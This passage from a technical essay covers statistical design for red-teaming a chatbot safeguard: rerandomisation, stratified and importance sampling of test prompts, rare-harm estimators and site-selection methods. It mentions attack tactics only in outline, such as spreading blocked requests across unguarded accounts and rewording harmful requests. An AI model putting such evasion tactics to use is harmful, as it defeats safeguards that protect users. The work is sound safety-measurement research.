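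Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025), in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?*, review the method. Common thresholds accept one draw in 100 or one in 1,000. In large samples, a simple comparison of averages then has this variance relative to complete randomisation:

1 − (1 − v)R²

R² is the share of the variance that the covariates explain, and v is the share of the covariates' imbalance that remains after redrawing. If the threshold accepts one draw in 100, v is almost zero with a single covariate and about 0.21 with ten. If those ten covariates explain half the variance, redrawing reduces the total variance by about 40%.

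Analysts can get the same precision in large samples by drawing once and adjusting for the covariates afterwards. But Ribeiro Junior and Branson found in simulations that rerandomisation still made adjusted estimates more precise in small samples, and made different methods of analysis agree more closely. That agreement limits another kind of manipulation, in which an analyst tries many combinations of covariates and reports the smallest p-value. Lu and Ding (2025), in *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking*, argue that this practice distorts p-values much less after rerandomisation, because adjustment changes little when the groups are already balanced.

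A very strict balance threshold turns random assignment back into a fixed assignment and weakens its protection against sceptics. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that if the experimenter draws K random assignments and keeps the most balanced, the shortfall from the best attainable result is at most 2√(ln K / N), where N is the sample size. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 40%. The protection improves with sample size unless K grows exponentially with N. They suggest limiting the number of draws to 100 or the number of units, whichever is smaller. With 100 draws, the chosen assignment has a better than 99% chance of being among the most balanced 5%.

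### Internal tests and evidence for a regulator

Banerjee and colleagues' theory predicts that a firm trying out new machinery will give it to its best teams, because the firm has few observations and only itself to convince. A pharmaceutical company seeking approval has to persuade regulators, doctors and investors, so it randomises. Banerjee and colleagues don't discuss AI, but a similar division seems reasonable for red-teaming.

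A developer choosing between two drafts of a safeguard may have time for only a few long attacks on each. If it has good records of how hard the attacks are, it can balance them by hand and lose little by not assigning them at random. But if the developer is presenting results to a regulator, the regulator has reason to doubt its choices. The developer could submit the list of prompts, the measure of balance and the number of draws before testing, and let an outside party make the draw. The analysis should then use the same redrawing rule, because a test that assumes a single unrestricted draw would misstate the uncertainty.

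None of these precautions addresses how the prompts were selected. A regulator may suspect that the developer left out the prompts most likely to defeat its safeguard, and randomly assigning the remaining prompts wouldn't rule that out.

### Running both versions on the same prompt

Much of this debate exists because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, once with the safeguard and once without, if each answer comes from a fresh session. The prompt's difficulty then affects both scores equally and cancels out, as does any unrecorded quirk of the prompt. In the example with harm scores, running all four prompts on both versions takes eight responses and has an expected squared error of 0.5. Running only two prompts on both versions takes four responses and has an error of 1, the same as the best fixed assignment, and nobody has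 to rate the prompts first.

This assumes that the safeguard has the same effect on every prompt. If the effect varies, two prompts give less information than four about its effect on the whole set. Chance also affects each response, so testers may need several from each version. If the safeguard is a filter that screens finished responses, testers can compare the same response with and without it, which also removes the chance variation between responses.

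Pairing works less well with human testers, because a tester who finds a trick on the first version will try it on the second. Half the testers can start with each version, but the first attack may still change the second, so it is often cleaner to give each tester one version. Assignment then matters a great deal because testers are few and their skills differ. Suppose six testers have past records of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 successful attacks. A random split into two groups of three gives an expected squared gap of 2.3 between the groups' average records, compared with 0.11 for the most even splits.

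Six of the 20 possible assignments are that even, so the developer can choose one of them at random without losing balance. But the smallest possible p-value from randomisation inference would then be 1/6, or about 17%, compared with 5% for a draw from all 20. The developer therefore has to choose between a more accurate estimate and a test that could reach the usual standard of significance. The theorem about sceptical audiences doesn't help with this choice, because its guarantee for randomised trials is very weak with only six testers.

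Adaptive campaigns raise a similar problem even when the attacker is a model. Each prompt depends on the previous reply, so the two versions soon receive different prompts. Testers could replay a successful attack on the other version, but an attack tuned to the unguarded system would probably make the safeguard look stronger than it is. It is fairer to run new campaigns against each version from the same starting goals, with the same budget. Testers can still pair the results by goal, but each campaign is a separate trial.

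Live users can't serve as their own comparison either, because an answer changes what they ask next. A developer can instead give the safeguard to randomly chosen accounts, and with millions of accounts it has little reason to balance the groups by hand. But all the designs above assume that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. An attacker with several accounts could break this assumption by moving blocked requests to an account without the safeguard. Harm would then fall in one group and rise in the other, so the test would overestimate the benefit of protecting everyone.

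If the accounts are a random sample of all users, a live test makes both selection and assignment random, as in Sudijono and colleagues' optimal procedure. But with the running example's traffic, 100,000 requests split evenly between the two versions would include only about 50 hostile requests for each version.

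## Estimating a population rate from deliberately chosen prompts

A random sample of user traffic contains few hostile requests, so testers learn little about them, even though they cause most of the harm. Testers can over-sample these requests and still estimate the harm rate among all users, as long as they know how heavily they over-sampled and correct for it. The estimate can be much more precise than one from a random sample of the same size.

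### The best split between classes

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical chatbot has logs of user requests, sorts them into the three classes and draws test prompts at random within each. It then multiplies each class's measured harm rate by the class's share of traffic and adds up the results. Call the share W, and let n be the number of test prompts from the class. A response is either harmful or not, so in a class with harm rate p, a single result has a standard deviation, S, of √(p(1 − p)). The estimate for all users then has

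variance = Σₜ Wₜ² Sₜ² / nₜ

Adding a prompt to a class lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². Moving a prompt from a class where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger improves the estimate. The best split therefore makes the reduction equal across classes, so n is proportional to W × S. This is Neyman allocation. With N prompts in total, the variance is then (Σₜ WₜSₜ)²/N.

| Class of request | Share of traffic (W) | Harm rate without safeguard | Standard deviation (S) | W × S | Best share of the test |
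|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.001% | 0.0032 | 0.00307 | 56% |
| Sensitive | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.0705 | 0.00205 | 37% |
| Hostile | 0.001 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 7% |

Ordinary requests make up more than half of the test prompts even though they cause less than 3% of the harm, because an error in their harm rate affects the population estimate 970 times as much as the same error for hostile requests. Hostile requests' share of the prompts is about 73 times their share of traffic.

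The next table compares this split with other ways of allocating 10,000 prompts. The true rate is 35.5 harmful responses per 100,000 requests, and the last two columns are also per 100,000 requests.

| Design | Ordinary prompts | Sensitive prompts | Hostile prompts | Standard error | Error that more prompts won't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 9,700 | About 290 | About 10 | 18.8 | None |
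| Fixed numbers matching traffic | 9,700 | 290 | 10 | 17.7 | None |
| Equal thirds | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 6.4 | None |
| Best split | 5,564 | 3,710 | 726 | 5.5 | None |
| Hostile prompts only | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 15.5 too low |

The best split has about a twelfth of the variance of simple random sampling, which would need some 117,000 prompts to be as precise. Sorting requests into classes helps very little if the developer samples them in proportion to traffic. Dividing the prompts equally among the three classes does nearly as well as the best split, and the developer doesn't have to guess harm rates first.

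The test of hostile prompts alone measures the harm rate on hostile requests very well, and weighting that rate gives the correct figure of 20 harmful responses per 100,000 from those requests. The test looks the most precise, but it omits the 15.5 per 100,000 that come from everyone else. At 10,000 prompts, that omission is still a smaller error than a random sample would typically make. The random sample becomes more accurate than the hostile-only test at about 15,000 prompts, and the best split does at about 1,300. The developer couldn't know this in advance, because the amount of omitted harm can't be estimated from the hostile-only test.

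### When the assumed rates or shares are wrong

To choose the best split, the developer has to guess the harm rates it is trying to measure. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose ordinary requests cause harm in 0.01% of cases, ten times the rate the developer assumed. The planned split then has a standard error of 13.5 per 100,000, compared with 12.1 for the best split under the true rates and 21.0 for a simple random sample.

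Neglecting a large class is a worse mistake. If the developer gave ordinary requests only 100 of the 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 31 even with the original harm rates, which is larger than a simple random sample would give.

The standard error of 5.5 also depends on ordinary requests being as safe as the developer believes, which the test can't confirm. At a harm rate of 0.001%, there is about a 95% chance that none of the 5,564 ordinary prompts will produce a failure. The formula for clean results would then give 95% confidence only that ordinary requests add fewer than 52 harmful responses per 100,000. Lowering that limit to 5 would take about 58,000 ordinary prompts with no failures. A developer who wants a firm upper bound should therefore test more ordinary requests than the best split includes.

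Weighting also makes some of the judge's mistakes change the estimate far more than others. Under the best split, each failure on an ordinary prompt adds 17.4 per 100,000 to the estimate, compared with 0.14 for each failure on a hostile prompt. A person should check every flagged response to an ordinary prompt before anyone relies on the estimate.

Wrong traffic shares do more damage than wrong rates because the shares are used to calculate the estimate. If the developer assumes that hostile requests make up 0.1% of traffic when they actually make up 0.2%, the estimate will centre on 35.5 per 100,000 instead of the true rate of 55.5, however many prompts the developer tests.

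Sampling test prompts from logged traffic largely avoids this problem, even when the classifier that sorts the requests is poor. In an earlier example, a classifier labelled 1% of ordinary requests as hostile, and applying the red team's 20% harm rate to every flagged request gave an estimate ten times too high. If the developer instead draws test prompts from the flagged requests, it will find that about 1.9% of them lead to harm. Flagged requests make up 1.07% of traffic, so multiplying the two rates gives the correct 20 per 100,000. The classifier's mistakes raise the standard error under the best split only from 5.5 to 6.5.

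Missed attacks reduce precision more than false alarms do. If the classifier put half of the hostile requests in the ordinary class, the estimate would still be right on average, but the original split would have a standard error of 14.3 because a few of the heavily weighted prompts from that class would be attacks.

Online platforms already measure harmful content in this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a machine-learning model helps set each item's probability of entering the sample, and a language model labels the sampled items. The system produces daily estimates with confidence intervals and can use one sample for many breakdowns. Label errors are a separate problem, which the paper examines with a sensitivity analysis.

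Reweighting requires known selection probabilities. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's real conversations over time, first selected 1,227 user messages without regard to whether answering them requires memory of earlier messages. It then searched 11,581 unused messages for ones that do require memory, and added 373 that passed a second check. It calculates rates for the traffic only from the first group, because a pooled rate would describe neither the traffic nor the searched messages. Reweighting the pooled messages would be difficult because nobody knows how likely the search was to miss a suitable message.

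### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same correction from whole classes to individual prompts. Testers draw n prompts from Q, record h = 1 for each harmful response and h = 0 for each harmless one, and multiply each result by the prompt's importance weight:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

If p(x) is the chance that prompt x gets a harmful response, the average of this estimate over all possible samples is

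Σₓ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × p(x) = Σₓ P(x) p(x)

Q cancels out, leaving the harm rate among users. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any Q that satisfies the coverage premise, meaning that Q can produce every prompt on which users might get a harmful response.

Q doesn't affect the estimate's average, but it strongly affects the variance. The variance is lowest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √p(x). In the running example, that gives 55% ordinary, 37% sensitive and 8% hostile prompts, almost the same as the best split between classes.

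If each prompt either always fails or never does, the best Q samples only failing prompts, in proportion to how often users send them. Every weight then equals the true harm rate, so a single sampled prompt would give the exact answer. Building this Q requires already knowing which prompts fail and how common they are, but it shows that red-teamers would ideally contribute failures whose relative frequencies match those among users. Repeatedly finding the same spectacular failure would be inefficient if users almost never trigger it.

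A poor Q can be much worse than random sampling. Suppose only 0.1% of the test prompts are ordinary, so each has a weight of 970. A test of 10,000 prompts will contain about ten of them, and in roughly 9,999 tests out of 10,000, none of the ten will fail. In the remaining test, a single failure adds about 9,700 per 100,000 to the estimate. These results average out to the correct 0.97 per 100,000, but no individual test comes close to it. The standard error calculated from a single sample usually won't reveal this problem, since most samples don't contain one of these rare, heavily weighted failures.

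Testers can limit the weights by mixing some of P into the test. If they draw a fraction α of their prompts from real traffic and the rest from Q, the weight becomes

w(x) = P(x) / [αP(x) + (1 − α)Q(x)]

The denominator is at least αP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. For a rare harm, the estimate's variance is at most about 1/α times that of a simple random sample of the same size.

In the running example, combining 5,000 random user requests with 5,000 prompts in the red-team set's proportions gives a largest weight of 2 and a standard error of 7.5 per 100,000. That is less than half the standard error of a purely random sample, even though the red-team mix was not designed for estimating rates. As before, the calculation assumes that the red team's prompts within each class resemble the users' prompts.

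We rarely know the probabilities that the formula needs for real red-team prompts, which are how likely the tester was to write a prompt and how likely a user is to send it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) avoids this problem by using artificial input distributions whose probabilities can be calculated. It estimates how often a random input makes a small model, with one to four layers, choose a given token (a unit of text). These probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

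Wu and Hilton allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling has about a 48% chance of producing even the most common target token, and almost no chance of producing the rarest. To check the estimates, they ran the models about 4.3 billion times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the target token, was more accurate than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Both approaches did better than random sampling.

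*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains a weakness of one extrapolation method, which splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. The parts can still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate. Importance sampling does not have this bias when the weights are correct.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if testers can calculate the ratio of each prompt's probability among users to its probability under the method. An automated attacker could record how likely it was to write each prompt, but the developer would still need a model of how users write to estimate how likely users are to send it.

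### Sampling prompts and sampling responses

A language model can give a harmful response to a prompt once and a harmless one the next time. An estimate of the user rate therefore has two sources of chance error, one from which prompts entered the test and one from which responses the model happened to give. If testers draw k prompts from the users' distribution and collect m responses to each, then

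variance = (variance of p(x) between prompts) / k + (average of p(x)(1 − p(x))) / (k × m)

Collecting more responses per prompt reduces only the error from random variation in responses to the same prompt. Suppose testers take 100 hostile prompts with an average harm rate of 20%. With one response per prompt, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If every prompt produces a harmful response 20% of the time, collecting 100 responses per prompt lowers the standard error to 0.4 points. If a fifth of the prompts always produce harmful responses and the rest never do, it stays at 4 points however many responses the testers collect.

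Importance sampling is much easier for responses than for prompts because a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to create a less safe version, sample responses from it, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version. They also mix the original model into the altered one, for the same reason that testers would mix P into Q. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the prompts.

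They first showed why single responses can mislead. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 random responses was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

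Angell and colleagues compared estimates from importance sampling with estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses per request. The two generally agreed, although importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. At a probability of one in 10,000, the reference sample contains one harmful response on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference sample contained none, so the remaining references for very rare harms tend to be too high. They acknowledge that these references are noisy. Their method also depends on an automated judge, and it needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

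### Rewording the same request

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request matters. They asked Grok-3, an xAI model, for 25 rewrites of each harmful request. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four of the requests, which left 309. The rewrites kept the meaning and included no deliberate trick for getting past refusals.

Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. In the most extreme published example, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about five in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst rewrite. The first figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but other evidence supports the general finding. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues collected 100 ordinary responses to each original and to its most harmful rewrite.

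| Model | Original requests with at least one harmful response | Worst rewrites with at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

These are the worst of 25 rewrites, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical change in wording. But the worst wording can matter more than the typical one for a population rate. If 24 versions of a request each have a one-in-ten-million chance of a harmful answer and the last has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the average across all 25 is about 400 times the typical value. A test with one version of each request would usually miss nearly all of the risk.

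A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the request in general. A developer would do better to test many wordings, ideally ones that users have written. Grok-3's rewrites show that wording matters, but they don't show how often users choose the riskier wordings.

### Sampling without an altered model

An altered model works well only if it produces the kinds of harm the original would. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, take every response from the original model instead. They start many responses at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy responses in the promising groups, drop some from the others and adjust the responses' weights.

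Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to turn harmful. The method can continue 50 copies from those two and 50 from the other 98. Each group keeps its total weight, so the first 50 copies share 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the other 50 share 0.98, or 0.0196 each. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end up harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased for any grouping, but bad grouping makes it noisy.

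Liu and colleagues' first experiment used a small model trained on simple stories. For one opening, an automated classifier rated about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations as toxic. Each run produced 14,336 continuations, and they repeated the runs with 40 random seeds.

| Grouping method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
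| Best combination of internal activations and toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 times |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 times |
| Random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 times |

Even the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the rate it was estimating. But it returned zero in only about 3% of runs, while ordinary sampling of the same size would find nothing toxic in about 84%. The reference figure is also imprecise, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million.

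Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method on the same opening and found a standard deviation of 3.72 per 100,000. Ordinary sampling would have given about 2.9, so the altered model made the estimate less precise in this test. Results from a tiny story model may not carry over to a modern chatbot, but the 10- to 20-fold saving isn't guaranteed.

On StrongREJECT prompts, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' altered-model method in the three categories that Liu and colleagues highlight for Llama 3.1 8B. For a disinformation prompt with a harm probability of 2.59%, weighted ensemble sampling estimated 2.23% and the altered-model method estimated 1.79%. But the weighted ensemble estimate had a spread between runs of about 0.52 percentage points, similar to the standard error of about 0.50 points from sampling 1,024 ordinary responses.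 At that harm probability, the harm is common enough that testers can simply sample responses.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when a developer later widens its definition of harm. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples. At the lowest threshold, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58%, while three versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2%. The altered model had concentrated on responses that met the old definition and produced too few of those that only the new definition covered.

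Other methods for estimating rare responses have been applied to problems further from safety testing. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used techniques from physics to estimate how often small story-writing models produce text with unusual readability scores or unusually low probability.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test

Importance sampling estimates the harm rate under a known distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It forecasts the highest such probability in a large deployment, where the model receives many more prompts from the same distribution than testers could try.

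The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score, plotted against that score, is close to a straight line at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

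For example, suppose the worst one in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst one in 1,000 have at least 1%. Between these points, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is about 4.6% for the worst one in 10,000 and 13% for the worst one in 100,000.

To test their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a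 standard curve to all the scores.

These errors are small for an extrapolation over two orders of magnitude, but a tenfold error can easily change a release decision. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, not of any harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

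The worst prompt's probability of failure is also a different quantity from the harm rate among users. One prompt that always fails and a thousand prompts that each fail 0.1% of the time add the same amount to the expected harm. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response in a deployment will be harmful. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous.

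All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the deployment distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method tends to overestimate risk in typical cases but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare group of prompts with a high failure rate. If such a group makes up one prompt in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 will miss it 99% of the time. A line fitted to ten points can't reliably reveal a group that hasn't influenced any of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) suggests comparing the highest scores in the test with those in a sample from deployment, but this works only up to the most extreme scores that both samples reach.

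Repeated attempts at the same goals allow a similar forecast. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. If testers make n attempts at each goal, the predicted success rate after N attempts is

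1 − (1 − success rate after n) × (n/N)^α

Here α comes from how the results vary between goals. If 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values are specific to the chosen set of goals and may change with a different set. A forecast of a persistent attacker's success on a benchmark must therefore still be transported to the user population.

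### Which studies used real traffic

Wu and Hilton used artificial token sequences, and Jones and colleagues used queries and instructions written by Claude. Angell and colleagues used benchmark requests, Grok-3's rewrites and some leading questions meant to draw out flattery or invented facts. Liu and colleagues used story openings and benchmark requests. None of the four studies estimated a harm rate on real user traffic, so their results measure how well the estimators work, not how often any chatbot harms its users.

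Williams and colleagues took anonymised conversations from a recent deployment, kept each one up to a chosen point and had the new model write the next response. These prompts come from P, at least as it stood recently, so they need no weights. But rare requests are as rare in the test as in real use, and OpenAI has proposed adding skewed sampling to address this.

A developer with such logs could combine the two approaches. It could over-sample conversations that a classifier flags as risky, take a random share of the rest, and record each conversation's probability of selection. For the most important prompts, it could then estimate small probabilities of harm with an altered model or a weighted ensemble. Angell and colleagues think it would be extremely valuable to model the safe prompts that people send and estimate failure rates on them.

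However, logs cover only past users. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they did not study how accurate their forecasts remain when the queries change.

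## Choosing which groups to test when the decision covers everyone

A developer that can switch a safeguard on or off for each type of use needs to know more than the average harm rate, because it has to choose well for every type, including those it never tests. Automated prompts can cover many types with little effort, but a red team of biologists or security specialists may have time for only two or three. The developer then has to work out which types to test to learn the most about the rest.

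Development economists have a similar problem. They can usually afford a field experiment in only a few places, but governments may use the results to make decisions about hundreds. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) judge each possible set of places by the policies that experiments there would lead to.

### Working backwards from the policy

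Their problem has five steps:

1. The researcher observes the characteristics of every site, such as average income.
2. The researcher picks a few sites for experiments.
3. Each experiment gives an estimate of the programme's effect at that site, which is the true effect plus random error.
4. A policymaker decides whether to run the programme at each site, tested or not.
5. The score is total welfare, which is the sum of (true effect − cost) over all sites that get the programme.

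Gechter and colleagues work backwards from step 4, where the policymaker should run the programme wherever its expected effect, given the results, is at least its cost. The researcher can therefore simulate any choice of sites in advance. Each simulation draws possible true effects from a prior, adds random error, applies the policymaker's rule and records the welfare. After thousands of repetitions, the best choice is the set of sites with the highest average welfare.

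The prior also determines how much a result at one site changes beliefs about another. If the researcher tests site A, the expected effect at site B changes like this:

new expectation for B = old expectation for B + [covariance of A and B / (variance of A + error variance)] × (result at A − old expectation for A)

For example, suppose the programme costs 4 at each site, and its expected effect is 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The experiment at A estimates the effect at 5.5, with a standard error of 1. If the two sites' effects have a correlation of 0.8, the expected effect at B rises to 4.6, and the policymaker should now run the programme there. If the correlation is 0.1, the expected effect at B rises only to 3.2, and the decision doesn't change.

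Testing A has no value for B in the second case, even though it slightly improves the estimate. It would also have little value if B's expected effect were 20, because no plausible result would change the decision. Gechter and colleagues call a site marginal if its effect has a reasonable chance of being either above or below the cost. The most useful experiments are therefore those that help predict effects at many marginal sites.

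### Mobile money in South Asia

Gechter and colleagues applied the method to a programme that teaches migrant workers and their families to send money home by phone. An earlier experiment had followed 813 migrants and their families on one migration route in Bangladesh, between Dhaka and the poor district of Gaibandha. For the new study, the researchers had to choose routes in Bangladesh, Pakistan and India, with 41 candidates in Bangladesh and 740 in India.

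Their preferred prior gives equal weight to two sources of information. One is an assumption that routes with similar lengths and household incomes have similar effects. The other is an economic model, fitted to the first experiment, of how migrants divide their earnings between themselves and their families. Combining the two allows for errors in the economic model.

The table shows expected welfare per migrant, averaged over all candidate routes in each country. A value of 0.024 is roughly equivalent to raising consumption by 0.6% for each member of a family of four, after costs.

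| Country | Best single route | Worst single route | Best pair | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Pakistan | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.103 |
| India | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.197 |

The choice of routes matters most in Bangladesh, where every route is marginal, meaning it has at least a 25% chance of being on each side of the cost. Many decisions in Pakistan and India are already fairly clear, so an experiment is unlikely to change them. When Gechter and colleagues counted only the marginal routes, the best pair did 41% better than the worst in Pakistan and 33% better in India.

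The best routes to test tended to be typical in length and income, and the worst were outliers. The original Gaibandha route was longer and poorer than most, which probably helped the programme succeed there but made it a less useful guide to other places. The route with the highest expected effect in Bangladesh was even more unusual.

Adding sites can lower expected welfare. A budget of about $175,000 could cover 8,000 surveys across two routes but only about 5,300 across six, because each new location adds costs. In Bangladesh, expected welfare began to fall at five or six routes, as the results from each became less precise. In Pakistan, it began to fall at three.

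These are forecasts made before the new experiments. Gechter and colleagues also scored the choices with the same prior they used to make them, so their method was bound to rank first. They also scored with other mixtures of the two sources, and choices made with any mixture still scored well.

### Random sites and the rule paired with them

Gechter and colleagues report in their abstract that, in simulations, an experiment at one randomly selected site could produce almost no benefit. Adding more random sites still left welfare well below the best attainable level.

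But they paired random sites only with a crude decision rule. Their "naive" policymaker averages the estimates from the tested sites, then runs the programme everywhere if the average exceeds the cost and nowhere if it doesn't. The policymaker who tests the best sites uses the full prior and decides separately for each route. So the comparison changes both the sites and how the policymaker uses the results.

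We can estimate from their tables how much of the loss comes from the choice of sites. The tables list expected welfare for the five best and five worst single routes in Bangladesh, all with careful updating. The other 31 routes must lie between these groups, so the average over all 41 is between about 0.006 and 0.020. A route chosen at random would therefore achieve, on average, between 25% and 85% of the best route's 0.024. Running no experiment would achieve at most 0.001, since careful use of extra evidence can't lower expected welfare under the policymaker's own prior.

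In Pakistan, testing even the worst single route achieves 93% of the welfare from testing the best one, given careful updating. In India, the figure is 95%. These percentages include routes where the decision was already clear. For marginal routes alone, the worst pair achieves 71% of the best pair's welfare in Pakistan and 75% in India. Random selection does lower welfare, especially in Bangladesh, but much of its poor performance comes from the crude rule.

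The same distinction matters for sites chosen because they look promising. Testing one or two of the most promising routes in Bangladesh led to worse expected outcomes than never running the programme when the policymaker used the crude rule. A policymaker who allowed for the unusual choice of routes avoided much of this loss. Gechter and colleagues say in another abstract of the work that the damage depends on how policymakers extrapolate the estimates.

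Real policymakers may follow something closer to the crude rule. Gechter and colleagues cite a study of Brazilian municipal officials who cared about an experiment's sample size but not its location. A developer would make the same mistake by applying the hypothetical safeguard to every request because it removed 90% of the harm on a red-team set.

### Where the chatbot's developer should test

In the hypothetical chatbot example, each class of request can be treated as a site. At the earlier exchange rate of 40 wrongful refusals to one harmful response, the safeguard has an expected net gain, measured in wrongful refusals, of 7.2 per hostile request, and an expected net loss of 0.01 per sensitive request and 0.005 per ordinary request. The table adds made-up standard deviations to represent the developer's uncertainty about these effects. Its last column shows how much the developer could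 expect to gain by learning the true effect in each class before deciding.

| Class of request | Expected net gain per request | Standard deviation | Chance that the planned decision is wrong | Value of knowing the truth, per 100,000 user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.005 | 0.001 | Below one in a million | About 0 |
| Sensitive | −0.01 | 0.03 | 37% | 22 |
| Hostile | 7.2 | 1 | Almost none | About 0 |

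The decision is close only for sensitive requests. The developer already knows enough to apply protections to hostile requests and leave ordinary ones alone, even though its estimate for hostile requests is much less precise in absolute terms.

A real test would reveal only part of the truth. If m is the expected net gain and s is the standard deviation of how far the test will shift it, the value of a test per request is

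s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. If testers compare the same responses with and without the safeguard, the red-team set's 200 sensitive prompts would be worth about 2 refusals per 100,000 user requests, and its 800 hostile prompts would add practically nothing. Using all 1,000 prompts on sensitive requests would raise the value to about 9. The normal approximation is rough with so few failures, but the ranking is clear.

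The developer may still need hostile prompts to find failures and to become confident about the 7.2. But once the decision for a class is clear, more prompts from that class help little in choosing a policy.

### Planning for the worst case

A developer may not trust itself to specify how effects in different groups are correlated. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, need only a limit on how much the effects at any two sites can differ:

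|effect at i − effect at j| ≤ C(i, j)

They then look for the sites that minimise the worst possible regret. Under certain conditions, this has the same solution as a standard problem in operations research, in which a company chooses where to open k warehouses to minimise the total distance from its customers to their nearest warehouse. The experiments correspond to the warehouses, and the limits C correspond to the distances.

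To see why, consider an untested group whose nearest tested group had a net effect of exactly zero. The effect in the untested group could be anywhere from −C to +C. Giving everyone the treatment could lose C, and giving it to nobody could forgo a gain of C. Giving it to a random half limits the loss to C/2 in both cases. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with k experiments and the best use of their results,

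worst-case average regret = ½ × average over all groups of (C between the group and its nearest tested group)

For this to hold, every limit must be more than about 1.25 times the largest standard error of the estimates the policymaker relies on. The limits must also be consistent with one another, so that two groups that are each close to a third can't be very far from each other.

In this invented example, a developer has four types of sensitive request. The numbers are upper limits, in percentage points, on how much the safeguard's net benefit can differ between types.

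| | Drug doses | Household chemicals | Laboratory methods | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | – | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Household chemicals | 1 | – | 2 | 5 |
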